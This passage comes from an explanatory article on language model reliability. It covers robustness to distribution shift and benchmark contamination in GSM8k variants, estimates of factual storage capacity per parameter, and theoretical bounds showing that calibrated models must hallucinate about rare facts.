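| Actual accuracy after the shift | 50% | 85.7% |
| Points lost | 10 | 4.3 |
| Effective robustness | 0 | 0 |

The small model loses more than twice as many points as the large one, but no more than expected from its original accuracy. If it had scored 54% on the unfamiliar questions instead of 50%, it would still have lost more points than the large model, but its effective robustness would be +4 points.

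*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that accuracy on the original test doesn't predict shifted accuracy in this way for every kind of shift. When two models are trained on different data, one can also look more robust merely because the original test suits the other better, so the paper recommends using several original tests. This matters for language models, which rarely share their training data. Where nobody has fitted a line, a rough substitute for the measure is to compare the proportion by which each model's odds of answering correctly fall, though this assumes a slope of one.

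### Fresh questions and memorized answers

Test questions often end up on the web and from there in training data, which is called contamination. A model may then recall answers it couldn't have worked out, so its score overstates its ability.

Suppose a model can solve a share $s$ of the problems and has memorized the answers to a share $m$ of the rest. It scores $s + (1-s)m$ on the published test and $s$ on a fresh one, so it loses $(1-s)m$. If $m$ is 10%, a model that can solve half the problems drops from 55% to 50%, while one that can solve 90% drops from 91% to 90%. The weaker model loses five times as many points with equal contamination, so a larger drop in a small model doesn't show that it memorized more.

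Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for this effect in GSM8k, a popular set of arithmetic word problems from 2021. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. In one, a street performer breaks three $3 guitar strings a week, and the task is to work out that he spends $468 a year on strings. The new problems were no harder for people, who solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones.

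The largest drop among the models was 8 points. In several families the small model lost clearly more than the large one:

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Points lost | Cut in odds | Points lost with another prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 27% | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 15% | 0.8 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 28% | 5.8 |
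| Yi-34B-Chat | 68.5% | 65.0% | 3.5 | 15% | 2.2 |
| Xwin-Math-7B | 55.2% | 49.2% | 6.0 | 21% | 3.3 |
| Xwin-Math-70B | 80.6% | 77.2% | 3.4 | 19% | 0.5 |

In the Xwin-Math family, almost all of the difference disappears after adjusting for original accuracy. Some of it remains for Llama-3 and Yi, but with about 1,200 questions in each test, chance alone can change the cut in odds by ten percentage points or more. The drop also depends on the prompt, which normally contained worked examples from GSM8k. When Zhang and colleagues used examples from elsewhere and a slightly different answer format, Llama-3-8B lost only 2.3 points, so its original drop wasn't due to arithmetic ability alone.

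Other families don't follow the pattern. Google's Gemma lost 1.5 points at 2 billion parameters and 4.3 at 7 billion. Code Llama gained 0.7 at 7 billion and lost 2.4 at 70 billion. The order reverses between two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 that accept prompts of different lengths.

A comparison at similar accuracy is less favorable to small models. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 56.6% on GSM8k and Llama-2-70B scored 55.2%, but Phi-2 lost 6.3 points on the new problems and Llama-2-70B lost 0.8. The difference was similar with the other prompt. The two models come from different developers, so training data could explain the difference, and Phi-2 still solved about half of the new problems.

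To test whether memorization was the cause, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8k questions, which is usually higher for text the model was trained on. Models that assigned the questions higher probabilities tended to lose more points, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.36). The Llemma models were trained on a few GSM8k problems but lost almost nothing. A math model built on Mistral-7B lost 7 points, although it didn't assign the questions especially high probabilities. Its developers had used synthetic data to train it to reason step by step, which may have taught it GSM8k's solutions indirectly. Developers can also overfit to a test that hasn't leaked into the training data, by choosing whichever version of a model scores best.

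The most accurate models of the time scored almost as well on the new questions as on the familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong enough model can solve the problems whether or not it has seen them. They think this is more likely than the explanation that developers filtered these models' training data more carefully, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination.

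### Changed numbers and extra steps

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. They also made harder versions by adding one or two conditions. For example, one original problem gives a per-minute price for a phone call and a lower price after ten minutes. The first harder version adds another price cut after 25 minutes, and the second also adds a discount on bills over $10. In another version, they added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer.

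| Model | Original | New names and numbers | One extra condition | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 89.0% | 83.7% | 72.0% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 89.0% | 82.5% | 75.8% | 53.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini (size undisclosed) | 95.0% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
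| GPT-4o (size undisclosed) | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |

When the names and numbers were changed, the larger Phi-3 models lost slightly more points than the smallest (6.5 for medium and 4.3 for mini), so this test gives no sign that small models are more fragile. The losses may be sampling error, because Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact, though a score on so few problems has a margin of error of six or seven points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argued for a test that treats both the original and the altered problems as samples, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under it. Most of their 25 models scored better on the original problems, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all the models answered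 the same 100. If the original numbers happened to make those problems a little easier, every model would show a drop.

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. This is consistent with memorization, because a remembered answer is still right after the names change but wrong after the numbers change. It is also consistent with weak arithmetic, since the new problems have slightly more three-digit answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3-medium could add numbers of this length almost perfectly, but smaller models may still make arithmetic errors.

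The extra conditions separate the Phi-3 models much more clearly. Mini and medium are almost level on the problems with new names and numbers, at 80.7% and 82.5%, but when two conditions are added, mini gets 37.5% right and medium 53.1%. Mini's odds of a correct answer fall to about a seventh of what they were, and medium's to about a quarter. Low starting accuracy can't explain this gap. Memorization can't either, because all of these problems are new. This gap is probably the study's best evidence that size helps, although it comes from a single model family and only 100 templates.

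Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models copy the steps of similar problems from training without working out what each quantity stands for. Accuracy falls by a larger proportion with the second added condition than with the first. Phi-3-mini keeps 79% of its accuracy after the first condition and only 59% of the remainder after the second, while Phi-3-medium keeps 92% and then 70%. If each condition only added a step with a fixed chance of error, the proportion should be the same each time. The second condition may just be harder, though, because the model has to calculate the bill before it can tell whether the discount applies.

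A training experiment gives stronger evidence that models rely on shallow procedures. After training on 10,000 problems with one extra condition, Phi-3.5 improved slightly on that type of problem but got worse on problems with two extra conditions. If it had learned a general method, it should have improved on both.

Altered numbers also cause errors in fact-checking. *NumPert* (2025) changed the figures in claims that models had to judge true or false. Replacing an exact figure with a correct approximation or range led models to reject true claims. No model was the most robust throughout, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B came closest among a group that included OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3. Qwen3-32B was also more robust than Llama-3.3-70B, which has about twice as many parameters. But these models have different developers, and some reasoned at length before answering, so the comparison doesn't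 isolate the effect of size.

### Irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues found the largest drops in accuracy on problems with an irrelevant clause. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both Llama-3-8B and OpenAI's much stronger o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding such a clause to the same problems lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy by 63 points and Phi-3-medium's by 53. The two models had almost the same accuracy without the clause, so the smaller model's loss is again larger even after adjusting for starting accuracy.

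These errors don't seem to come from not knowing how to solve the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, none with the irrelevant clause, so the model only had to repeat the method with new numbers. Some models did much better, but others still used the extra number, and their accuracy hardly changed.

The models may have had a good reason to use the extra detail. People rarely mention a detail for nothing, and a reader could take the remark about small kiwis as a hint to leave them out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 replication, tested this idea. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, hadn't released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so the replication used 945 new ones that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written. GPT-4o, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 all lost accuracy on these, by about as much as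 in the original study. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117 problems. On those, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

The result suggests that ambiguity caused most of the drop in these three models, but with 117 problems the test could miss a real loss of a few points. Using one language model to pick out the clearly irrelevant clauses may favor clauses that other language models easily ignore. When Opus 4.6 was the judge, it kept about three times as many clauses, and the losses were still indistinguishable from zero. The replication didn't include any small open model, and Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's size, so it doesn't show whether a model like Phi-3-mini would also recover once the ambiguous clauses were gone.

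Other research suggests that the content of the extra text matters more than its presence. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) added increasing amounts of distracting text to GSM8k and to AIME25, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the amount of added text for most models, and fell further when that text contained numbers. This may be because the models tend to use every number they are given.

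*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) altered the reasoning leading to an answer but not the question. Redundant steps did almost no harm at any model size, but small models were much worse at recovering from inserted arithmetic errors. The average robustness score rose by 0.19 with every tenfold increase in parameters, from about 0.4 in the smallest models to between 0.8 and 0.9 above 500 billion. Larger models are usually better at arithmetic, so some of this trend may reflect their accuracy rather than a separate benefit of size.

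### Typing errors and unusual tokens

Typing errors produce unfamiliar tokens. Researchers can study the effect of such tokens without changing the text by splitting words at random places, so that "Canberra" might become "Ca", "nber" and "ra". *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) did this with Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All three are distilled models and probably share a training recipe, which makes this a better test of the effect of size than most.

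On MGSM, a multilingual set of math problems, all three sizes scored between 44% and 45% with normal tokens. Random splitting cost the 4-billion model 21% of its score (roughly 9 points) and the 14-billion model 16% (roughly 7 points). These losses can be compared directly because the models started level. On MLQA, a multilingual reading test, the 4-billion model lost 14.7% of its score and the 14-billion model 10.8%, but they started at 47.6 and 65.3. If these scores are treated as accuracies, both models' odds of a correct answer fell by about a quarter. Larger size therefore seems to bring a modest benefit on the math problems and none on the reading test beyond what higher accuracy predicts.

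### A new subject domain

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) studied the effective robustness of over 350 language models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. It compared their scores on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, with their average scores on 15 other question sets, some of which covered new domains such as Amazon reviews, news stories and medical articles. Almost all the models did worse on the other sets, and for most of them the SQuAD score predicted how much worse.

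To isolate the effect of size, Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) different sizes of GPT-2 and of BERT, an older Google model, on SQuAD and compared them. Effective robustness was not strongly related to the number of parameters. Larger versions did better in new domains mainly because they were more accurate on SQuAD itself. But even the largest GPT-2 is small by current standards, so this finding may not hold for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

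How a model was adapted to the task mattered more. Models given only instructions or a few examples in the prompt kept more of their accuracy in new domains than models fine-tuned on SQuAD. The best fine-tuned model beat the best prompted one by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. Increasing the number of fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024 lowered the effective robustness of GPT models.

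This matters for small models because developers often fine-tune them for a single task and compare them with a large general model that they have only prompted. The small model may match the large one on the task's test but do worse when users ask questions unlike those in the test. The cause could be the fine-tuning rather than the model's size, and a large model fine-tuned on the same narrow data might lose just as much.

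## How many facts a model can store

A model that answers a factual question without looking anything up has to rely on what its parameters contain. A small model has fewer parameters to store facts in, which is the most direct way size itself, apart from training, could make it less reliable. Researchers measure how much a model can store by counting facts in bits.

### Counting facts in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of $n$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 n$ bits. If a person could have been born in any of 500 years, finding the right year takes about nine questions that each halve the list, because $\log_2 500 \approx 9$. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) also uses about nine bits for an institution's founding year, assuming it falls between about 1500 and 2025.

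A model can also store part of a fact. If it gives the right answer a probability of $p$, it has stored

$$\log_2 n - \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits. A model that has narrowed the 500 years down to ten, and considers those ten equally likely, gives the right year a probability of 0.1. It has stored 5.6 of the 9 bits, but if it has to name a year it will be wrong nine times out of ten.

### Two bits per parameter

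Nobody knows how many bits of fact a real training text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got around this by inventing people and choosing their attributes at random:

| Attribute | Options | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
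| City of work | Follows from the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

They turned these attributes into short biographies, using 50 sentence templates per attribute in random order, and trained models from scratch on nothing else. The models used a slightly modified GPT-2 design and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. The number of people ranged from 10,000 to 10 million. To measure storage, Allen-Zhu and Li used only the probabilities of the tokens that carried facts, so learning the sentences around them did not count. They included the names, which add about 7 bits per person when there are a million people.

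When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. Models with many narrow layers stored as much as those with a few wide ones, and the designs behind Llama and Mistral did about as well. If the biographies contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, a model could recall almost all of them.

The models could also use most of what they had stored. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half. This depended on the varied wording of the biographies. When each person had only one biography with fixed sentences, the models stored almost as much, but earlier work by the same researchers had found that models trained this way could answer almost no questions about what they had stored.

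Storage fell under less favorable conditions:

| Condition | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, parameters then rounded to 8 bits | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, parameters then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| 1,000 exposures, mixture-of-experts model, per total parameter | about 1.5 |
| 1,000 exposures, seven eighths of the text junk | about 0.8 |
| 100 exposures | 1 |
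| 100 exposures, seven eighths of the text junk | about 0.05 |

The mixture-of-experts model used under 9% of its parameters for each token but lost only about a quarter of its storage capacity, so total parameter count is the better guide to how much such a model can store. Li also found that, in released models, total parameter count predicts factual recall better than active parameter count does.

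The "junk" consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, the junk cut storage of those facts by a factor of 20. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did not reduce storage. Putting a special token in front of every useful text, like the domain name of a web page, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Developers can therefore get a model to store far more useful facts without adding parameters.

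### Rounding the parameters

People who run small models on phones or laptops often round the parameters to save memory, which is known as quantization. A parameter normally takes up 16 bits, so rounding it to 4 bits cuts the memory by three quarters. Allen-Zhu and Li's results give the storage per gigabyte:

| Bits used for each parameter | Parameters per gigabyte | Facts stored per gigabyte |
| --- | --- | --- |
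| 16 | 0.5 billion | 1 billion bits |
| 8 | 1 billion | 2 billion bits |
| 4 | 2 billion | 1.4 billion bits |

By this measure, 8-bit parameters store the most facts in a given amount of memory. A 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would hold 4.9 billion bits, about as much as a 2.5-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. But Allen-Zhu and Li tested only one rounding method, applied after training, and they suggest that good 4-bit models may need rounding during training as well.

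Rounding did less harm in tests on released models. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Llama and Qwen models with the originals. Rounding usually made factual recall worse, especially for the smaller models in a family, but it occasionally improved recall. The 4-bit versions didn't always do worse than the 8-bit ones. One possible reason for the smaller effect is that the synthetic models were full or nearly full, while released models may have unused capacity.

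### Why another estimate is higher

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings of 64 tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and a string carried 704. As they added strings, the amount a model memorized rose and then leveled off, and they took the highest value as its capacity. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

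The two studies measure different kinds of memorization. A random string has only one form and the model only has to continue it from its beginning, so everything it retains counts towards the total. In the biographies, a fact appears in many different sentences, and the model has to connect it to a name. The model also uses some of its parameters to learn the wording of the sentences, which doesn't count. The 3.6 bits are closer to raw storage, and the 2 bits to what a model can use to answer questions.

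Morris and colleagues describe the lower figure as an estimate made through quantization. Quantization can't explain the gap, because Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits before applying it. Neither figure holds for all models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar test with random labels on another family of small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models).

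### A budget for three sizes

If these rates hold for larger models, the budgets are:

| Parameters | At 1 bit (100 exposures) | At 2 bits (1,000 exposures) | At 3.6 bits (random strings) | Invented people at 2 bits, not counting names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 1 billion bits | 2 billion bits | 3.6 billion bits | 42 million |
| 7 billion | 7 billion bits | 14 billion bits | 25 billion bits | 294 million |
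| 70 billion | 70 billion bits | 140 billion bits | 252 billion bits | 2.9 billion |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. They put Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and the textbooks at no more than 16 billion (100,000 books of 160,000 words each). Their estimate, which they did not measure, implies less than 0.7 bits per word. Their sample biography has 47.6 bits in 54 words, or about 0.9 bits per word. At that density the total would be 18 billion bits, which would take a 9-billion-parameter model to store. Textbooks repeat each other a great deal, so the true figure could well be lower. Either way, storing this knowledge seems to take several billion parameters, not hundreds of billions.

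Real models of this size recall far fewer facts. The 8- and 9-billion-parameter models that Chhikara tested answered about 5% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. Even Llama-2-70B, with ten times the theoretical capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model, correctly answered only 19% of the questions about very popular entities in *Head-to-Tail* (2023), a test that sorts its questions by how well known their subjects are.

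### Why models know less than they could hold

The most important reason is probably that most facts appear too rarely in the training text. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained models with up to 500 million parameters on real facts, mainly from a table of 10 million companies. They defined a model's capacity as the size of the largest set of facts of which it could reproduce 95% without error. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters. As in the biography experiments, it also grew with the number of passes through the data, up to about 1,000. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models memorized almost no facts accurately. Developers usually make about one pass through their training text, so a fact has to appear many times in that text for a model to memorize it.

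Lu and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 training passes to memorize all 15 billion facts in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. This estimate is loose because it extends a trend line to a model more than 3,000 times the size of their largest. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) also points out that Lu and colleagues' results were still improving at up to 1,000 passes, so longer training might reduce the number of parameters needed.

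Learning language and skills also uses some of a model's capacity. Lu and colleagues found that a model memorized fewer facts when it was also trained on a language task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Morris and colleagues found a related effect with ordinary web text. Their models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, then lost some of that detail as they learned general patterns. Released models are trained on far more text than they can memorize. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so at 3.6 bits per parameter it can store about one bit for every 520 tokens.

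Models also store facts inefficiently. A person who learns that Zhang is a company's legal representative can name either one given the other. Lu and colleagues' models had to learn each direction separately, which took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. The same was true of facts that follow from others, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes. The exception was closely related attributes, such as a company's type and its type code, which a model could learn more easily together than apart. The Wikipedia estimate counts each fact only once, so it understates the capacity a model needs.

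Later training can also erase facts a model learned earlier. One of Lu and colleagues' models recalled 21% of company longitudes after training on those alone, but none after further training on who wrote which books. Developers mix their data, so the loss in practice is surely smaller, but a rare fact that appears only early in training may be lost in the same way.

### Why rare facts suffer most

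The frequency of facts on the web roughly follows a power law, in which a few facts are extremely common and most are rare. Suppose a training text contains a billion different facts, and the fact at rank $r$ appears $10^9/r$ times. Then the top million facts appear at least 1,000 times each, and the next 9 million at least 100 times. The other 99% appear fewer than 100 times, and about half of all the facts appear only once.

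A model with limited capacity mostly stores the facts at the top of this list. When Lu and colleagues trained models on two kinds of facts and showed them one kind more often, the models memorized more of that kind and less of the other. A smaller model therefore gets less far down the list. In the example, if users ask about each fact as often as it appears in the text, a model that has stored the top 10 million facts can answer about 78% of their questions, and a model that has stored the top 100 million can answer about 89%. Storing ten times as many facts adds only 11 percentage points because users seldom ask about the extra facts.

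This could help explain why Llama-2-70B does only modestly better than the 7-billion-parameter version on world-knowledge tests, despite having ten times the parameters. In a comparison that Allen-Zhu and Li mention, the two models scored 63.6% and 48.9% on a set of these tests. The larger model may store far more additional facts than the scores reflect, but most of them would be too obscure for the tests to cover.

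Language models in 2022 already recalled facts better when their training text mentioned them more often. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the documents in several model families' training text that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as "Dante" and "Florence" for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of trivia questions right when there were around 10 such documents, and over 55% when there were 10,000. These counts overstate how many documents support the answer, since only a third of the documents in a sample contained enough information to answer the question.

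People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rare questions, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. To test the cause directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It could not drop much on questions with few, because the first model had also done badly on them.

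Their results also show that the cutoff isn't sharp. BLOOM-176B correctly answered a quarter of the questions that had about 10 relevant documents, well below the 35 passes that Lu and colleagues' models needed. This is partly because Lu and colleagues set a strict standard of 95%, and because some trivia answers are easy to guess. A very small model also misses many common facts. Even on questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was more than four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version.

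On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by a steady amount each time its size was multiplied by a fixed factor. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and found that a model would need over $10^{18}$ parameters to match people who could read the relevant text. That is millions of times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so it isn't a realistic forecast, but it does suggest that storage capacity isn't the only problem. At 2 bits per parameter, such a model could hold $2 \times 10^{18}$ bits, about 500,000 times the roughly $4 \times 10^{12}$ bits in the English part of BLOOM's training text.

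If larger models recall more rare facts, they probably also learn more from each exposure. Li cites a 2024 finding that models with 7 billion parameters acquire facts much more effectively than models with 1 billion. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines model size and topic frequency in a single formula for predicting recall. However, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), concludes that larger scale has raised average performance while failures on rare knowledge persist.

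### Capacity and guessing

In the formula $h \approx (1-k)\,g$, a model's capacity sets an upper limit on $k$, the share of facts it has stored, but does not determine $g$, the rate at which it guesses when it lacks a fact.

Partial knowledge can make a model more likely to guess and its guesses harder to spot. Lu and colleagues found that their models could sometimes give the right longitude for a company that wasn't in the training data, because its name included a region. The models could also estimate a company's registered capital from whether its name suggested a fruit shop or an investment firm. A model that has stored only the decade of someone's birth can name a plausible year. Whether it gives a year, gives just the decade or says that it doesn't know depends largely on how its developers trained it.

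## Why some false statements are statistically unavoidable

Even a model that could store its whole training text would lack the facts that the text leaves out. Training a model to predict text also leads it to make statements about those facts, and most of those statements will be false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves a lower limit on how often a base model makes such false statements.

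### Estimating what the training text leaves out

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A model that hasn't read this can't derive it. The inequality 572 < 120,523 may also be missing from the training text, but a model can get it right by learning how numbers work. There is no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts like this wrong.

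The *missing mass* is the share of new text that concerns facts missing from the training text. Nobody can observe it directly, but Good–Turing estimation approximates it closely by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text by the total number of factual statements there. If one statement is removed from the training text at random, it is new to the remaining text only if its fact appears nowhere else. The next statement that someone writes should be new about equally often.

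Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays:

| | People | Statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birthday appears once | 20 million | 20 million |
| Birthday appears 20 times | 4 million | 80 million |

Of the 100 million birthday statements, 20 million are about people who appear only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. Those people make up 83% of everyone mentioned, but the rate is a share of statements. About 20% of the birthday statements in new text from the same sources will therefore be about people who don't appear in the model's training data.

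A model that imitates this text well will produce such statements about as often as the text does, but it can only guess the dates, and a guess is right about one time in 365. Out of 1,000 birthday statements the model generates, about 200 will be about unfamiliar people, and all but one or so of those will be false.

### The calibration condition

The example assumes that the model imitates its text well, and the theorem states this assumption as a calibration condition. Here, calibration compares how often a model generates statements with how often they occur in real text. Let $g(y)$ be the probability that the model generates statement $y$, and $p(y)$ the probability that $y$ is the next statement in real text. The model is calibrated if, among all the statements that it generates with probability $z$, the average real probability is also $z$:

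$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(y) \mid g(y) = z\bigr] = z$$

A model that only repeated true statements from its training text would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated. It would assign zero probability to birthdays missing from that text, although they make up 20% of new birthday statements.

Kalai and Vempala's bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

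Here sr is the singleton rate, $|F|$ and $|H|$ are the numbers of true and false statements that would sound plausible, and $n$ is the number of training documents. The proof starts from the total probability that the model gives to unseen statements. If the model is calibrated, this is close to the missing mass, and so to the singleton rate. Some unseen statements are true, but the proof assumes that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely than another. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, so the model will rarely generate a true unseen statement by luck.

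The theorem assumes ideal conditions in which the training text contains no errors, each document states at most one fact, the world doesn't change, and there are no prompts. Kalai and Vempala expect more hallucination in practice, but they say some features of real text, such as documents that state several facts, could reduce it.

The term $300|F|/|H|$ also limits which facts the bound covers. It is negligible for lunches because there are so many possible combinations of people, meals and restaurants. But each person has only 364 wrong birthdays, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82. Subtracting that from a singleton rate of 20% gives a negative number, so this version of the bound doesn't establish a minimum hallucination rate for birthdays.

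### Generating and judging

Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues proved a more general result, covering prompts and other kinds of errors, in a 2025 paper for OpenAI. They showed that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid, because the probabilities of a model that generates only valid statements can be used to tell valid statements from errors.

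Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. In the judging test, half of the items are valid statements, which appear as often as they do in real text, and half are random errors. The model accepts a statement if it would generate it with a probability above $1/|E|$. If it misjudges a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the items (the letters stand for "Is-It-Valid"), the share of errors in the text it generates is

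$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration at this one threshold. It is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often real text contains them.

The inequality holds because each kind of misjudgment implies errors in the model's output. Suppose the model accepts a tenth of all the errors. It generates each of them with a probability above $1/|E|$, so they make up more than a tenth of its output. Now suppose it rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of real text. If it is calibrated, about a tenth of its own output must also lie below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that output, so the rest is errors. The inequality has a factor of 2 because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

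In the birthday example, 20% of the test items are about unfamiliar people. The model can't tell their right birthdays from wrong ones, so it misjudges about half of these items, or 10% of the test. Doubling this gives back the 20%. For questions with arbitrary answers, the paper derives a bound that again holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

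Here $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The singleton rate now counts questions that are answered exactly once in the training data, not counting "I don't know". With 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the correction terms are 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. If people ask about each birthday as often as the training text mentions it, a calibrated base model must therefore give false answers at least 18% of the time.

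The paper also explains why base models should be nearly calibrated. If a model generates statements above the threshold too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by a number slightly above one would improve its predictions of real text. Training rewards better predictions, so it should make this adjustment in any model flexible enough to allow it.

### Errors from a poor model

A model can also misjudge statements because it can't represent the rule that separates valid ones from errors. Let $\text{opt}(G)$ be the lowest misjudgment rate that any model in a family $G$ can achieve. Then every model in the family satisfies

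$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{opt}(G) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The paper's example is the trigram model, a common design in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end with "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it has to make the same prediction for both. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

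Large models can also be poor models for some tasks. When asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. The correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells out the word before answering and counts correctly without needing additional parameters.

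### What the bounds imply about size

The singleton bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Kalai and Vempala's version holds for any learning algorithm, so a larger model trained on the same text has the same minimum hallucination rate. More text lowers this minimum only if it repeats enough of the facts that appeared once, and new text usually adds other facts that appear only once.

A small model may still make many more false statements than a large one, because it also fails to store facts that appear often. A published article is usually listed in several places, so its title is seldom a singleton, and the theorem does not explain why a model would get it wrong. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible reason why models invent references.

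Neither paper compares small and large models, but the poor-model bound could be used to compare them. A model that can't store a fact can judge statements about it no better than a model that never read the fact. Its minimum hallucination rate would then depend on all the facts it lacks, not just the singletons. This is an inference from the bound, and it assumes that the facts are arbitrary and have many plausible wrong versions.

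The difference could be large. In the earlier example of a text with a billion facts, where the fact at rank $r$ appears $10^9/r$ times, the singleton rate is about 2.4%. A calibrated base model that had stored the 100 million most common facts would be wrong in about 11% of its factual statements, and one that had stored only the top 10 million would be wrong in about 22%. Most false statements from either model would be about facts that were in its training text.

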